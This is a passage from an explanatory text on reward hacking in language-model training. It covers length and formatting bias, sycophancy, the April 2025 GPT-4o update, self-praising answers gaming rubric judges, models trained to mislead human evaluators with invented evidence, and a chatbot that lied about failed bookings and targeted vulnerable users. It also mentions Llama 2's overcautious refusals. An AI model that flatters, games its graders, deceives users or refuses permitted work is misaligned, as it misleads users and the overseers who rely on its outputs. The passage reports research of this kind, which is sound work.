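The wedding parties and the "pls halp" summaries came from training runs that went visibly wrong. Ordinary chatbot training produces milder exploits all the time, and most of them are features that good answers often have too, such as extra detail, bullet points, bold headings or careful qualifications. When a reward model gives such text a high score, it may have learned the raters' preferences incorrectly, learned them correctly, or given far too much weight to a preference the raters really have.

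### How much of the reward gain was length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained Llama models with 7 billion parameters on three sets of comparisons. WebGPT contains human judgments of answers to general questions. Stack uses votes by Stack Exchange users on technical answers. RLCD contains better and worse replies that a language model was prompted to write. Answers grew longer in all three cases, and the researchers asked how much of the rise in reward came from length alone.

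To find out, the researchers sorted answers into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared scores within each bucket before and after training. If answers of about 100 tokens score 1 and answers of about 200 tokens score 2, both before and after training, then training that only moves all the answers from the short bucket to the long one doubles the average score without raising the score within either bucket.

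| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before and after training (tokens) | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of the reward gain that remains at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Comparisons in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between length and reward-model score | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Win rate against the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
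| Win rate against the starting model, length as the only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The 2% for WebGPT is less reliable than it looks, because the trained policy wrote so few short answers that the buckets barely overlapped. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the answers shorter, the share rose to 15%, so length still accounted for most of the gain. Stack's share may be higher partly because its answers were already close to the length limit before training.

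The last row of the table comes from an experiment without any reward model. With L as a target length (156 tokens on WebGPT), the reward was

1 − |length/L − 1|

so an answer of 156 tokens earned 1 and an answer of 78 tokens earned 0.5, whatever they contained. A panel of OpenAI models, standing in for human judges, then compared the results with the starting model's answers. The length-only policies won about as often as the policies trained on learned reward models.

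Singhal and colleagues traced the problem mainly to the reward models. They tried several changes to the reinforcement learning, including penalizing length and removing long answers from training, but answers still grew longer whenever training worked at all. The raters preferred longer answers only slightly. On WebGPT the longer answer won 55.7% of the time, which corresponds to a score advantage of 0.23 in the Bradley–Terry formula. But among eight answers to the same question, the reward model's scores correlated with length at 0.72.

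A slight preference for longer answers can become a reward model's main criterion when it learns little else. On most comparisons, the reward models stayed nearly undecided throughout training. The comparisons they predicted confidently were mostly won by the longer answer, and most of their confident mistakes were on comparisons won by the shorter one. Balancing the WebGPT data so that length gave no clue lowered the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing.

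The reward model's preference for longer answers comes from the raters, but most of the weight it gives to length is error. Correcting that weight would reduce padding but might not end it, because training rewards even small increases in score and an extra sentence is easy to write.

Reward models don't inherently favor long answers either. One that Singhal and colleagues trained on judgments of harmlessness slightly favored short ones, with a correlation of about −0.3 between length and reward, perhaps because a brief refusal is usually harmless.

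### Does length carry real information?

Longer answers often contain more information. Lambert notes in *Lecture 9* that users of Chatbot Arena, where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models, tend to prefer long and complete answers, which strike them as more thorough, helpful and trustworthy.

Some of the evidence from Singhal and colleagues supports this. One test question was which mixture a strong magnet will separate. The starting model answered paper cups and plastic cups. The trained policy correctly chose iron nails and aluminum nails and also went through the other options, but it wrongly said that a magnetic force between the two metals drives them apart.

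The length-only experiment is better evidence, because the judges did not simply reward long text. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48% of the time on WebGPT, with answers averaging 141 tokens. The length-only policy won 56% of the time with shorter answers, averaging 118 tokens. The researchers suspect that the KL penalty explains the higher win rate, because a policy that must write more while staying close to normal text may write more descriptively instead of repeating itself. Without the penalty, the answers grew to 167 tokens and the win rate fell to 53%.

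But in the same experiment, the policy trained on the learned reward model won only two percentage points more often than the length-only policy, though it wrote nearly twice as many tokens per answer (230). The printed examples suggest what filled the extra length. When a user asked why adults don't roll out of bed, the starting model gave one sentence about muscle memory. The trained policy wrote a paragraph about muscle control, discomfort, fear of injury, medical conditions and medication, and concluded that it was "mostly a matter of choice and comfort".

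Stack is the clearest counterexample. After the researchers balanced its comparisons for length, the resulting policy wrote 148 tokens per answer, fewer than the starting model. The judges preferred these answers to the ordinary policy's 257-token answers 57% of the time. So at least for technical questions, a reward model can learn what makes an answer useful without relying on length. Balancing did not work on RLCD, where the scores still correlated with length at 0.62 and the judges liked the resulting policy less.

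The same problem appears in the step-by-step reasoning that models write, as well as in their answers. A survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describes reward models that grade each step of an argument and give longer steps higher scores even when the logic is the same. It also describes policies that repeat thoughts or make useless self-corrections, which look like careful reasoning.

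### Bold text, lists, links and emoji

Formatting is easier to isolate than length, because removing bold type from an answer leaves every word in place. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) collected answers that contained a given feature, removed that feature, and had GPT-4 and several reward models choose between the two versions, using 200 pairs for each feature. An unbiased scorer would pick the version with the feature about half the time.

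They had no such matched pairs for people, so they counted how often each feature appeared in the winning and losing answers from about 50,000 Chatbot Arena votes.

| Feature | Arena users: share of winning and losing answers with it | GPT-4 Turbo picks it | FsfairX | ArmoRM | OffsetBias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 7.6%, 4.5% | 89.5% | 95.5% | 98% | 77.5% |
| Lists | 38.8%, 31.7% | 75.8% | 68.5% | 50.5% | 84% |
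| Exclamation marks | 18.5%, 15.8% | 80.5% | 28.5% | 34.5% | 38% |
| Links | 1.2%, 1.1% | 87.3% | 64.5% | 27% | 62% |
| Emoji | 0.7%, 0.6% | 86.8% | 15% | 55% | 28% |

(The last three columns are reward models.)

Arena users tended to prefer answers with bold text and lists, but had almost no preference for links or emoji. Their votes compared different answers, so some of this preference may be for better models that also use more formatting. GPT-4 favored every feature. The reward models disagreed with one another on nearly every feature except bold text.

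The reward model FsfairX turns small differences in its training data into strong preferences. In the 700,000 comparisons used to train it, bold text appears in 2.4% of the preferred answers and 1.7% of the rejected ones, while emoji appear in 0.5% of the preferred answers and 0.6% of the rejected ones. The model's preferences go in the same directions, but it picks bold text 95.5% of the time and emoji 15% of the time.

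These percentages overstate the problem in one respect. When two answers are identical except for bold type, even a tiny bonus for bold decides every pair, so a win rate near 100% shows the direction of a bias but little about its size. Zhang and colleagues did find that the bonus is sometimes large enough to matter, at least for GPT-4, which in some cases chose an answer with worse content because it used bold.

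Very few examples are enough to create such a bias. The researchers removed formatted answers from a dataset and trained a reward model on the rest, which then picked lists 51% of the time. They then added comparisons in which the version with a list beat the same answer without one. When these made up 0.14% of the data, at most about 100 pairs, the figure rose to 71.5%. At 0.7%, it was 77.5%. Adding the same share of comparisons that favored bold text raised the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%.

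The policy then amplified what the reward model had learned. Bold text and lists spread further when the policy kept writing new answers for the reward model to judge than when the reward model labelled a single fixed batch. After a first round on 20,000 prompts, the policy that kept writing new answers was already about as biased as one trained once on all 60,000. Deleting suspicious examples was not enough, because even the reward model that had seen no formatted answers in training led a chat model to use more bold text and lists.

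Deleting them also removed 57% of the comparisons and made the reward model less accurate. A more successful method gave the reward model two outputs, one for quality and one for formatting, and penalized any correlation between the quality score and the amount of formatting. The bias toward bold fell from 89% to 54.5% and the bias toward lists fell from 92.5% to 54%, while accuracy on a standard test stayed about the same.

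For bold text, reward models exaggerate a real preference. For emoji and links, Arena users show almost no sign of a strong preference either way, so the reward models' large and conflicting biases look like errors or quirks of the people who labelled the data.

### Lists are a true copy, jargon and vagueness are not

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested people and four reward models on the same matched pairs of answers. To make each pair, a language model rewrote an answer to add one feature, then rewrote the result to remove it, so both versions had been rewritten and differed mainly in that feature. For each of five features, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the paper compares the majority's choice with each reward model's. All four reward models were trained on Skywork, a public collection of comparisons. Choosing at random would mean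 disagreeing with the majority half the time.

The reward models' preference for structured answers, mostly lists, reflected what people wanted. The models picked the structured version 89.5% of the time, and their choices differed from people's on only about 15% of pairs. In the training comparisons, structured answers had also won 65.5% of the time when only one of the two answers was structured.

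When one answer had more jargon or was vaguer than the other, the reward models' choices differed from people's more than half the time. One jargon-filled answer about exercise used the phrase "hemodynamic homeostasis" where the plain version referred to healthy blood pressure. A vague answer said that exercise helps with weight and supports health, while the specific version explained that it reduces visceral fat and so lowers inflammation. When one answer was padded, the reward models picked it 60.1% of the time, and their choices often differed from people's.

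The reward models seem to have learned their mistaken preference for jargon from the training data. Answers with jargon had won 54.4% of the comparisons in which only one side used it, probably because technical terms tend to appear in more expert answers. When the researchers changed only an answer's vocabulary, people no longer favored jargon, but the reward models still did. This is a small-scale version of the problem in *Magical Categories*. The labels fitted both "expert answers are good" and "technical words are good", and no comparison in the data separated the two.

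Bharadwaj and colleagues added labelled comparisons in which the answer with the unwanted feature lost. This reduced the reward models' disagreement with people by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and only 3.4 for padding, without lowering the models' general accuracy. For lists and for agreement with the user, it overcorrected, and the models' preferences matched people's slightly less than before.

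The results for jargon and vagueness support claim 1, because the reward models gave high scores to text that people had rejected. They don't support claim 2, because a vague answer about exercise, though poor, is still recognizable as an answer.

### Stock evasions and useful uncertainty

Hedging can mean a stock evasion or a useful statement of uncertainty. A stock evasion, such as "As an AI language model…" or a reflexive suggestion to consult a professional, stays the same whatever the facts are. A useful statement of uncertainty is specific to the question and gives the reader something to check, such as telling someone that a rash is probably an allergy but that a fever would point to an infection.

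Lambert lists stock phrases, uninformative hedging and excessive refusals among the typical signs of overoptimized chatbots. The best-known refusal came from Meta's Llama 2, which would not explain how to "kill" a Linux process (stop a running program), citing harm to living beings. Lambert attributes such refusals largely to an overly cautious period in AI development. If so, the scoring may have reflected what developers wanted at the time, and their mistake was wanting too much caution.

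Hedge words by themselves seem to raise a reward model's score very little. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (October 2026), Puri and Prakash examined a widely used public reward model built on Llama 3.1. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.34 with answer length but only 0.07 with the number of hedge words, where 1 means two orderings match perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

A reward model can still learn to favor hedging by accident. The researchers trained this one on 1,000 pairs of medical answers in which both answers gave sound advice and the label favored the politer one. The correlation between its scores and hedge words rose to 0.26 because the politer answers happened to contain 37% more hedge words.

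This may also have affected how the reward model scored content. Before the extra training, it never scored harmful advice above sound advice in 799 test pairs. Afterwards it did so in 9.5%. Puri and Prakash point out that the harmful test answers contained more hedges on average, but also that the politer training answers were less specific, which could have had the same effect.

Counting hedge words cannot separate evasion from useful uncertainty. In one of the training pairs, someone has pounding headaches every afternoon at work. The losing answer is more heavily qualified, but it names two possible causes, caffeine withdrawal and eye strain. The winning answer expresses sympathy and recommends water and breaks, but names no cause. Training on pairs like this teaches a reward model to prefer the less informative answer.

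This and the results on vagueness suggest that the reward models' errors have more to do with missing content than with hedging words like "perhaps". People and reward models disagreed badly about vague answers, which can still sound confident. Neither experiment measured whether reward models properly reward useful expressions of uncertainty.

### Errors that a whole group of reward models shares

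If a reward model's mistakes were mostly accidents of its own training, a text that it scored too highly would usually get lower scores from other reward models. Using several together, as an ensemble, should therefore catch the mistakes. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested this idea at Google in *Helping or Herding?* (2023).

They trained five language models from scratch that differed only in their random starting values and in which part of the training text they saw. They made five reward models from each, again varying the random seed. For each task, the 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary comparisons, but they diverged when picking the best of many answers. Out of 16 answers, two reward models made from different language models picked different ones more than half the time. Much of what any one reward model scores highest is therefore particular to that model.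 This fits the guess that "thoghtwise" and the swearing in OpenAI's summaries came from chance in a single run.

Combining five reward models improved results on Reddit summaries. When a single reward model chose the best of many samples, its choice beat the starting model 85.3% of the time. The rate rose to 87.3% with five reward models trained from the same base model, and to 90% with five trained from different base models. In one example, an ensemble lowered the score of an off-topic reply that a single member had rated highly. In another, every member gave a high score to a wordy reply that failed to answer the user.

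Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for changes in the text that every member had encouraged:

- A chatbot trained to be helpful put lists in about half its answers when it trained on the ensemble, and also when it trained on three of the five members separately.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length, and the longest stretch of characters they shared with the post doubled too.
- News summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and contained fewer numbers, presumably because a summary that states less has less to get wrong.

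About 8% of the answers in the helpfulness data contained a list, and the share was roughly the same among preferred and rejected answers. The raters had shown no visible preference for lists, yet several reward models independently acquired one. In the Skywork comparisons, a preference for lists accurately reflected the choices in the data. Whether such a preference is an error therefore depends on who made the comparisons and which answers they chose between.

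Nobody has established why the reward models all scored lists higher. Perhaps lists went along with something else that the raters did reward, such as completeness, and every reward model learned to reward the lists instead. The researchers explain more generally that ensembles capture uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers, but far from the training data their members can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

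Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, reached a more hopeful conclusion after testing two cautious ways of combining reward models' scores. One takes the lowest score in the group, and the other takes the average and subtracts a penalty for disagreement. Each method practically eliminated overoptimization in best-of-n sampling, even when a quarter of the training labels were deliberately flipped. In reinforcement learning, both methods worked when the researchers added a small KL penalty.

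The two results differ partly because the groups measured quality differently. Coste and colleagues used a larger reward model as the judge, as Gao and colleagues had, so they could miss any error that it shared with the smaller models. Eisenstein and colleagues trained on human labels and counted lists and characters directly. Cautious scoring cannot help with an error that all the reward models share. If five reward models all score a padded answer between 2.8 and 3.1, the lowest score is still 2.8, and there is almost no disagreement to penalize.

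Later researchers have made ensembles cheaper by letting the members share most of their parameters, and *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews several such designs.

 Cheaper ensembles do not by themselves solve the problem, because members that share more parameters are also likely to share more mistakes.

### Llama 4 Maverick, scored by people

In April 2025 an exploit of this kind succeeded with human scorers. Meta advertised that Maverick, one of its new Llama 4 models, had reached second place on Chatbot Arena with a rating of 1417. The model on the leaderboard was an "experimental chat version" that differed from the one Meta released. Lambert describes its answers as long, full of emoji and relentlessly enthusiastic, while the released Maverick had a reasonable tone. The released version ranked far lower when it was added to the leaderboard later.

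LMArena, which runs the site, published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that they showed longer and more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena also changed its policies. Meta replied that it experiments with many versions and that this one was optimized for chat, according to heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. The rules did not specifically forbid customized models, and Meta had labelled the model as experimental.

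People read the answers and voted for them, so the high ranking could have arisen without any reward model error. It is less clear which features they preferred, because the two versions may have differed in more than style. Length, formatting or the enthusiastic tone are more likely reasons than emoji, for which the Arena votes that Zhang and colleagues counted show almost no preference. Voters don't always want more text. Lambert notes that many people credit the earlier Llama 3's good standing on the same site to a personality more succinct and clever than its rivals'.

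Maverick is close to Yudkowsky's machine with a perfect concept of a smile. The votes correctly recorded which answer people chose when they saw two side by side, but the mistake was making that choice the goal.

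## Reassurance, flattery and persuasive wrong answers

Padding and bold type mostly waste a reader's time. Comfort, praise and confident arguments can do more damage, because people act on what a chatbot tells them about their health, their plans or their code. Both reward models and people often give such text high scores.

### Stock comfort in overtrained models

An early case comes from *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), in which Anthropic, the company behind the Claude chatbots, had a language model do part of the raters' job. The model read pairs of replies and picked the less harmful one according to one of 16 written principles. One principle favored the reply that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. Anthropic trained the reward model on these 182,831 comparisons and on 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness.

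When training against the reward model went on too long, some replies became overly harsh. Others contained stock comfort such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", which appeared in answers to most prompts written to provoke harmful output. In one example, a user asks whether white people are superior to other races. The model correctly calls the idea false and harmful. It then assures the user that they are worthy exactly as they are and offers to listen if they want to talk, although nothing in the question suggested that they needed comforting.

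A likely reason is that a kind sentence makes almost any reply sound more like a friendly person wrote it. Anthropic's previous chatbots had a different stock phrase, "I can't answer that". Their raters had been told simply to choose the more harmless reply, and evasive replies are usually more harmless. The new models were almost never evasive, and the stock phrase seems to have changed along with the judge's instructions.

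Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction and accusation, and used all 16 principles instead of one for every label. They also made the labels less confident, which limits how much any one feature can add to a reply's score. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a label that gives one reply a 99% chance of being better trains the reward model toward a gap of 4.6 points between the two scores, while a 60% label trains it toward a gap of only 0.4. When the judging model reasoned step by step before choosing, it usually ended up almost certain, so the researchers limited its probabilities to between 40% and 60%. They judged from reading samples that these changes made the replies better and more varied, but it is unclear how much each change helped.

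### How often flattery beats a correct answer

A model is sycophantic when it seeks human approval in unwanted ways. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found sycophancy in all five chatbots it tested, which came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The chatbots praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when the user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The chatbots could all say who wrote each of 15 famous poems, but they often went along with a user who credited a poem to the wrong poet.

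To see whether human raters had encouraged this, the researchers took 15,000 of Anthropic's human comparisons and had GPT-4 describe each pair of answers by 23 features. They then fitted a model to predict the raters' choices from those features. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, but the effect was modest: no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6%. Truthfulness also helped.

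A more direct test used 266 prompts in which a user states a common misconception and asks for a comment. For each prompt, Sharma and colleagues told a model to agree with the user, generated 4,096 answers, and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. They compared this sycophantic answer with two truthful ones, one that only corrected the user and one that also explained why the user was wrong.

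The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the sycophantic answer higher than the bare correction 95% of the time. This figure probably exaggerates how much the model favors flattery, because the bare correction had no detail and the sycophantic answer was the most persuasive of thousands. The explained correction is a fairer comparison, and the reward model usually scored it higher than the sycophantic answer. On the hardest misconceptions, however, the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

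Crowd-workers, who could not look anything up, compared the sycophantic answers with the explained corrections. They too usually chose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder, and they chose the sycophantic answer, in the paper's words, "a non-negligible fraction of the time". The workers were also judging somebody else's mistake, and people who hold the misconception themselves may like agreement more.

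Optimization had mixed effects on sycophancy. Some sycophancy was present before the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, and during that training biased praise and the repetition of users' mistakes both became more common. But when the researchers used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from another model, the chosen answers repeated users' mistakes and agreed with their wrong answers less often.

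The same reward model consistently picked less sycophantic answers when the researchers put a short exchange before each conversation, in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees. The model had evidently learned something about the difference between truth and flattery that its usual scores did not fully reflect. Yudkowsky drew a similar distinction in his argument with Hibbard, between a machine's knowledge and the rule by which it scores outcomes.

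In another experiment, the researchers drew 4,096 answers for each misconception from a model they had prompted to be sycophantic. On the hardest misconceptions, Claude 2's reward model ranked a sycophantic answer first about 75% of the time. A judge that always chose a truthful answer when there was one would have ended up with a sycophantic answer only about 25% of the time. So for roughly half of these misconceptions, the reward model ranked a false answer above an available truthful one.

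In a later paper, *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of models from five families to find where in training one kind of sycophancy arises. Models that had only learned to predict text rarely dropped an answer because the user objected, but every version with further training did. If the objection named an alternative, most of these versions gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. The further training includes imitation of written examples as well as training on preferences, so reward models may not be the only cause.

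It is also unclear how sycophantic these replies seem to users. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) object that research on sycophancy doesn't measure how people perceive the replies. Sharma and colleagues, for example, had GPT-4 judge whether feedback had become more positive. The corrections of misconceptions don't depend on such perceptions, since an answer that endorses a false belief is wrong even if no one finds it flattering.

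### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test, reported by Bloomberg, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and ChatGPT wrote the affirmations they requested, celebrating hunger and dizziness.

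Within days, OpenAI published *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, in which it blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. OpenAI's later, more detailed *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. The update had also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and brought in fresher data.

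Each of these changes had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. As an invented example, suppose the main signal scores a flattering reply 1 point below an honest one, and each of three changes moves the balance 0.4 points toward flattery. With two changes, the flattering reply is still 0.2 points behind. With all three it is 0.2 points ahead, and training begins to favor it.

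OpenAI called this an early assessment, and neither account describes an experiment that removed only the thumbs signal from the update. The signal is still a plausible cause. OpenAI noted that user feedback sometimes favors more agreeable replies, although a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher whose reaction appears in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought that using thumbs-up data at all was risky.

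OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, but none of the ones it used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought its behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive results from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

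The trial with users had much the same weakness as the reward. Both relied on whether people liked a reply soon after reading it, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well in the trial.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the instructions that ChatGPT receives before every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let personality problems block a launch even when the metrics are good.

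### Answers that grade themselves

Developers have increasingly replaced a single learned score with a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. A language model judges which criteria the answer meets, and the reward is typically a weighted total. This judge serves as the reward model, and policies have learned to exploit it in a new way, by writing in the answer that it meets the criteria.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI wrote rules against this when it trained Kimi K2. According to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), a version of K2 judged its own answers against several rubrics, including two rules intended to eliminate reward hacking. One forbids opening with a compliment such as "Good question!", and the other forbids any sentence explaining why the answer is good or how well it fulfills the request. For tasks with detailed instructions, Moonshot added a separate check for answers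 that claim to have followed the instructions when they haven't.

Moonshot's rules against self-praise also discourage phrases such as "I might be wrong", and other parts of the rubric reward a single decisive answer. The report acknowledges that K2 may therefore sound more certain than it should on ambiguous questions.

Self-praise can work on a judge because the judge looks for text showing that a criterion has been met, and a sentence announcing that the answer covers every requested point looks like such evidence. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports that policies had learned to claim that their answers were correct or complied with the rubric, and that the judge could give these answers high scores. The researchers regraded the suspicious answers, telling the judge not to reward claims alone. They withdrew credit when the passage quoted as evidence was missing, was only a heading, or asked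 for an answer without giving one.

High scores also make a rubric less useful for further training, because reinforcement learning depends on differences in score between answers to the same prompt. At one stage of training, the rubric gave full marks to all eight answers on 41.2% of prompts, so those prompts no longer provided any differences to learn from.

A bad answer can score well even when the judge applies the rubric correctly, because the rubric may leave out things that matter. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud et al., 2026) compared a trained model with the one it started from. Strong judges preferred the trained model when they followed the rubric, but similar judges preferred the original when they compared the answers without a rubric. The rubric gave credit for covering many points and did less to penalize wordiness, factual errors and irrelevant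 material.

In medicine this can make an answer dangerous even if it contains the right advice. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that, in an experiment on clinical consultations, rubric training raised coverage of the required content by 5 points but lowered the appropriateness of the answers by 28 points, to less than half its starting level. One answer advised seeking emergency care only after 2,000 characters. An answer to "My baby has a fever" ran to more than 10,000 characters and still failed both criteria physicians had set for it.

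*RubricArmor* (2026) describes a proposed remedy that leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so that the policy never optimizes the same rubric twice. Its own method looks for faults in a rubric and repairs them before training starts.

### Persuading evaluators of wrong answers

A flattering answer may be wrong, but a reader who knows about flattery can guard against it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training also makes wrong answers harder to detect. They had people judge answers that models gave before and after training, and the researchers already knew which answers were correct.

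The first task was reading comprehension. A model with 7 billion parameters read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose one of two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it against two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. They then paid 35 experienced readers to decide within three minutes which answer was right, and doubled the pay for a correct decision.

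In the second task, another 7-billion-parameter model wrote Python programs. A program was correct if it passed all of its tests (34 on average), but in training the model was rewarded if its program passed the two easiest. This reward imitated the evaluators, who in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own. Ten students with Python experience then had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on any input.

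The models' answers became barely more accurate, but people approved of them more often:

| | Reading, reward from judgments of arguments | Reading, reward from Arena votes | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

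After the language model was trained against the first reward model, its arguments made evaluators less accurate than random guessing on the reading task. The evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Both the original model and the trained model invented evidence, but the trained model's was better. The original's inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and it might start by defending one answer and end by defending the other. In one case, the trained model supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with invented statistics, and the evaluator agreed with the answer and cited the statistics as a reason.

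The trained model's programs had fewer helper functions and a more tangled structure, which made mistakes harder to find by reading the code. Evaluators had to rely on tests, and the trained model's wrong programs often passed every test they wrote, while the original model's usually failed the first test. In one pair, only the trained model's program fooled its evaluators, even though it passed 26.8% of the official tests and the original model's passed 58.3%.

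The programming result may be relevant to ordinary training, even though rewarding a program for passing two easy tests seems to invite this sort of cheating. The reward's correlation with the evaluators' judgments was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 correlation between evaluators. The evaluators also wrote their own tests, which the policy never saw in training. The reading task produced the same effect with a reward model trained on Arena votes, a common source of training data.

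The time limit is a more serious objection. Nobody can read a 5,000-token passage properly in three minutes, so the evaluators had to rely heavily on the model's argument. With an hour each, they would surely have caught more errors. But the limit was the same before and after training, and on the programming task the evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. Many chatbot users also spend only a minute or two checking an answer.

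Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for actual correctness. These models did become more accurate, and when they were wrong, they misled people far less often. Much of the effect is therefore due to the imperfect reward rather than to reinforcement learning alone.

### Manipulation aimed at a few users

Unlike the policy in Wen and colleagues' experiments, a chatbot that learns from its own users has information about who will judge its answer, because users reveal a great deal about themselves as they talk. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what a model might learn from such information.

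They started with Llama 3, an 8-billion-parameter chatbot that Meta had already trained to be safe, and had it talk to simulated users played by other language models. The simulated users rated the conversations, the researchers trained the chatbot on the best and worst of them, and the cycle began again. There was no separate reward model, so the simulated users' ratings served as the score. The conversations took place in four settings:

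- Users of a therapy chatbot wanted support for something harmful, such as drug use or violence, and rated the chatbot well if it encouraged them. It learned to do so.
- Users wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed, and they gave poor ratings if the chatbot mentioned the error. It learned to lie that the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip.
- Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and gave better ratings if they tried it and enjoyed it. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks.
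- Users asked political questions that revealed their own opinions. The chatbot learned to agree strongly, however extreme the opinion was.

These behaviors appeared within a few rounds of training. But Williams and colleagues had set up the simulated users to reward them, and real people in therapy often value a hard truth. So the researchers made most of the simulated therapy users sensible. Only a small share still rewarded harmful encouragement, and their descriptions suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot.

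Even when only 2% of users were of this kind, the chatbot learned to recognize them and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The same trained model behaved well in one conversation and harmfully in another that differed only in its description of the user's character.

A chatbot can learn to give harmful encouragement only to susceptible users even when they are rare, provided that it can recognize them and meets enough of them in training. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible, and harmful encouragement gains 1 point with each of them and loses 1 point with anyone else. Encouraging everybody changes the average score by 0.02 − 0.98, a loss of 0.96 points. Encouraging only the susceptible users raises the average by 0.02 points, and the gain stays positive however rare they are.

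The obvious remedies worked poorly. Mixing in ordinary safety training did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up 75% of the data. The researchers also had GPT-4o mini remove harmful conversations before each round of training, which often helped. In the booking setting, however, this filtering stopped the chatbot from lying but taught it to steer users away from booking, which is harder to notice or object to than a false confirmation. For example, the chatbot asked whether users really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

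Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity mostly failed to detect these models. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no differently from the original. When the researchers let the model write out its reasoning before it replied, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

None of the users were real, and the setting where people try something harmful and enjoy it is unrealistic, as the researchers point out. The experiment therefore cannot show how often a deployed chatbot would behave like this, but it does show that training on user ratings can teach a model to treat a vulnerable minority differently. The same thing happened with Google's Gemma 2 models, at sizes up to 27 billion parameters.

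### Why harmful text can look normal

Raters mark down the errors they notice, so a reward model trained on their choices learns to penalize those errors but not the ones they overlook. Training a language model against its scores therefore removes the visible mistakes first. In the reading task, for example, the trained model stopped contradicting itself but kept inventing evidence.

The flaw is only partly in human judgment. Claude 2's reward model ranked some truthful answers lower than it could have, and the judges in rubric training accepted boasts that a careful person would have ignored. But where people and the scorer share a weakness, the policy can earn a high score with text that a person would also approve of. Such text is usually fluent and on topic rather than strange.

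For this reason, how strange an exploit looks is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. Nobody would act on a summary that ends in "pls halp", and any developer who read one would know that training had gone wrong. But people are likely to use a wrong program that passes their own tests. Wen and colleagues add that developers cannot rely on reading a few samples, because the samples may persuade them too. They connect this to Christiano's warning that people could lose control of AI while believing they still had it. The chatbot that learned to target 2% of its users would be even harder to catch this way, since the other 98% received good advice.

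## Goblins in ChatGPT: readable words that nobody asked for

Flattery scores well partly because people like it. ChatGPT also began mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in answers about unrelated subjects, a habit that is much harder to trace to anyone's taste. The main account is OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026).

### How OpenAI traced the habit

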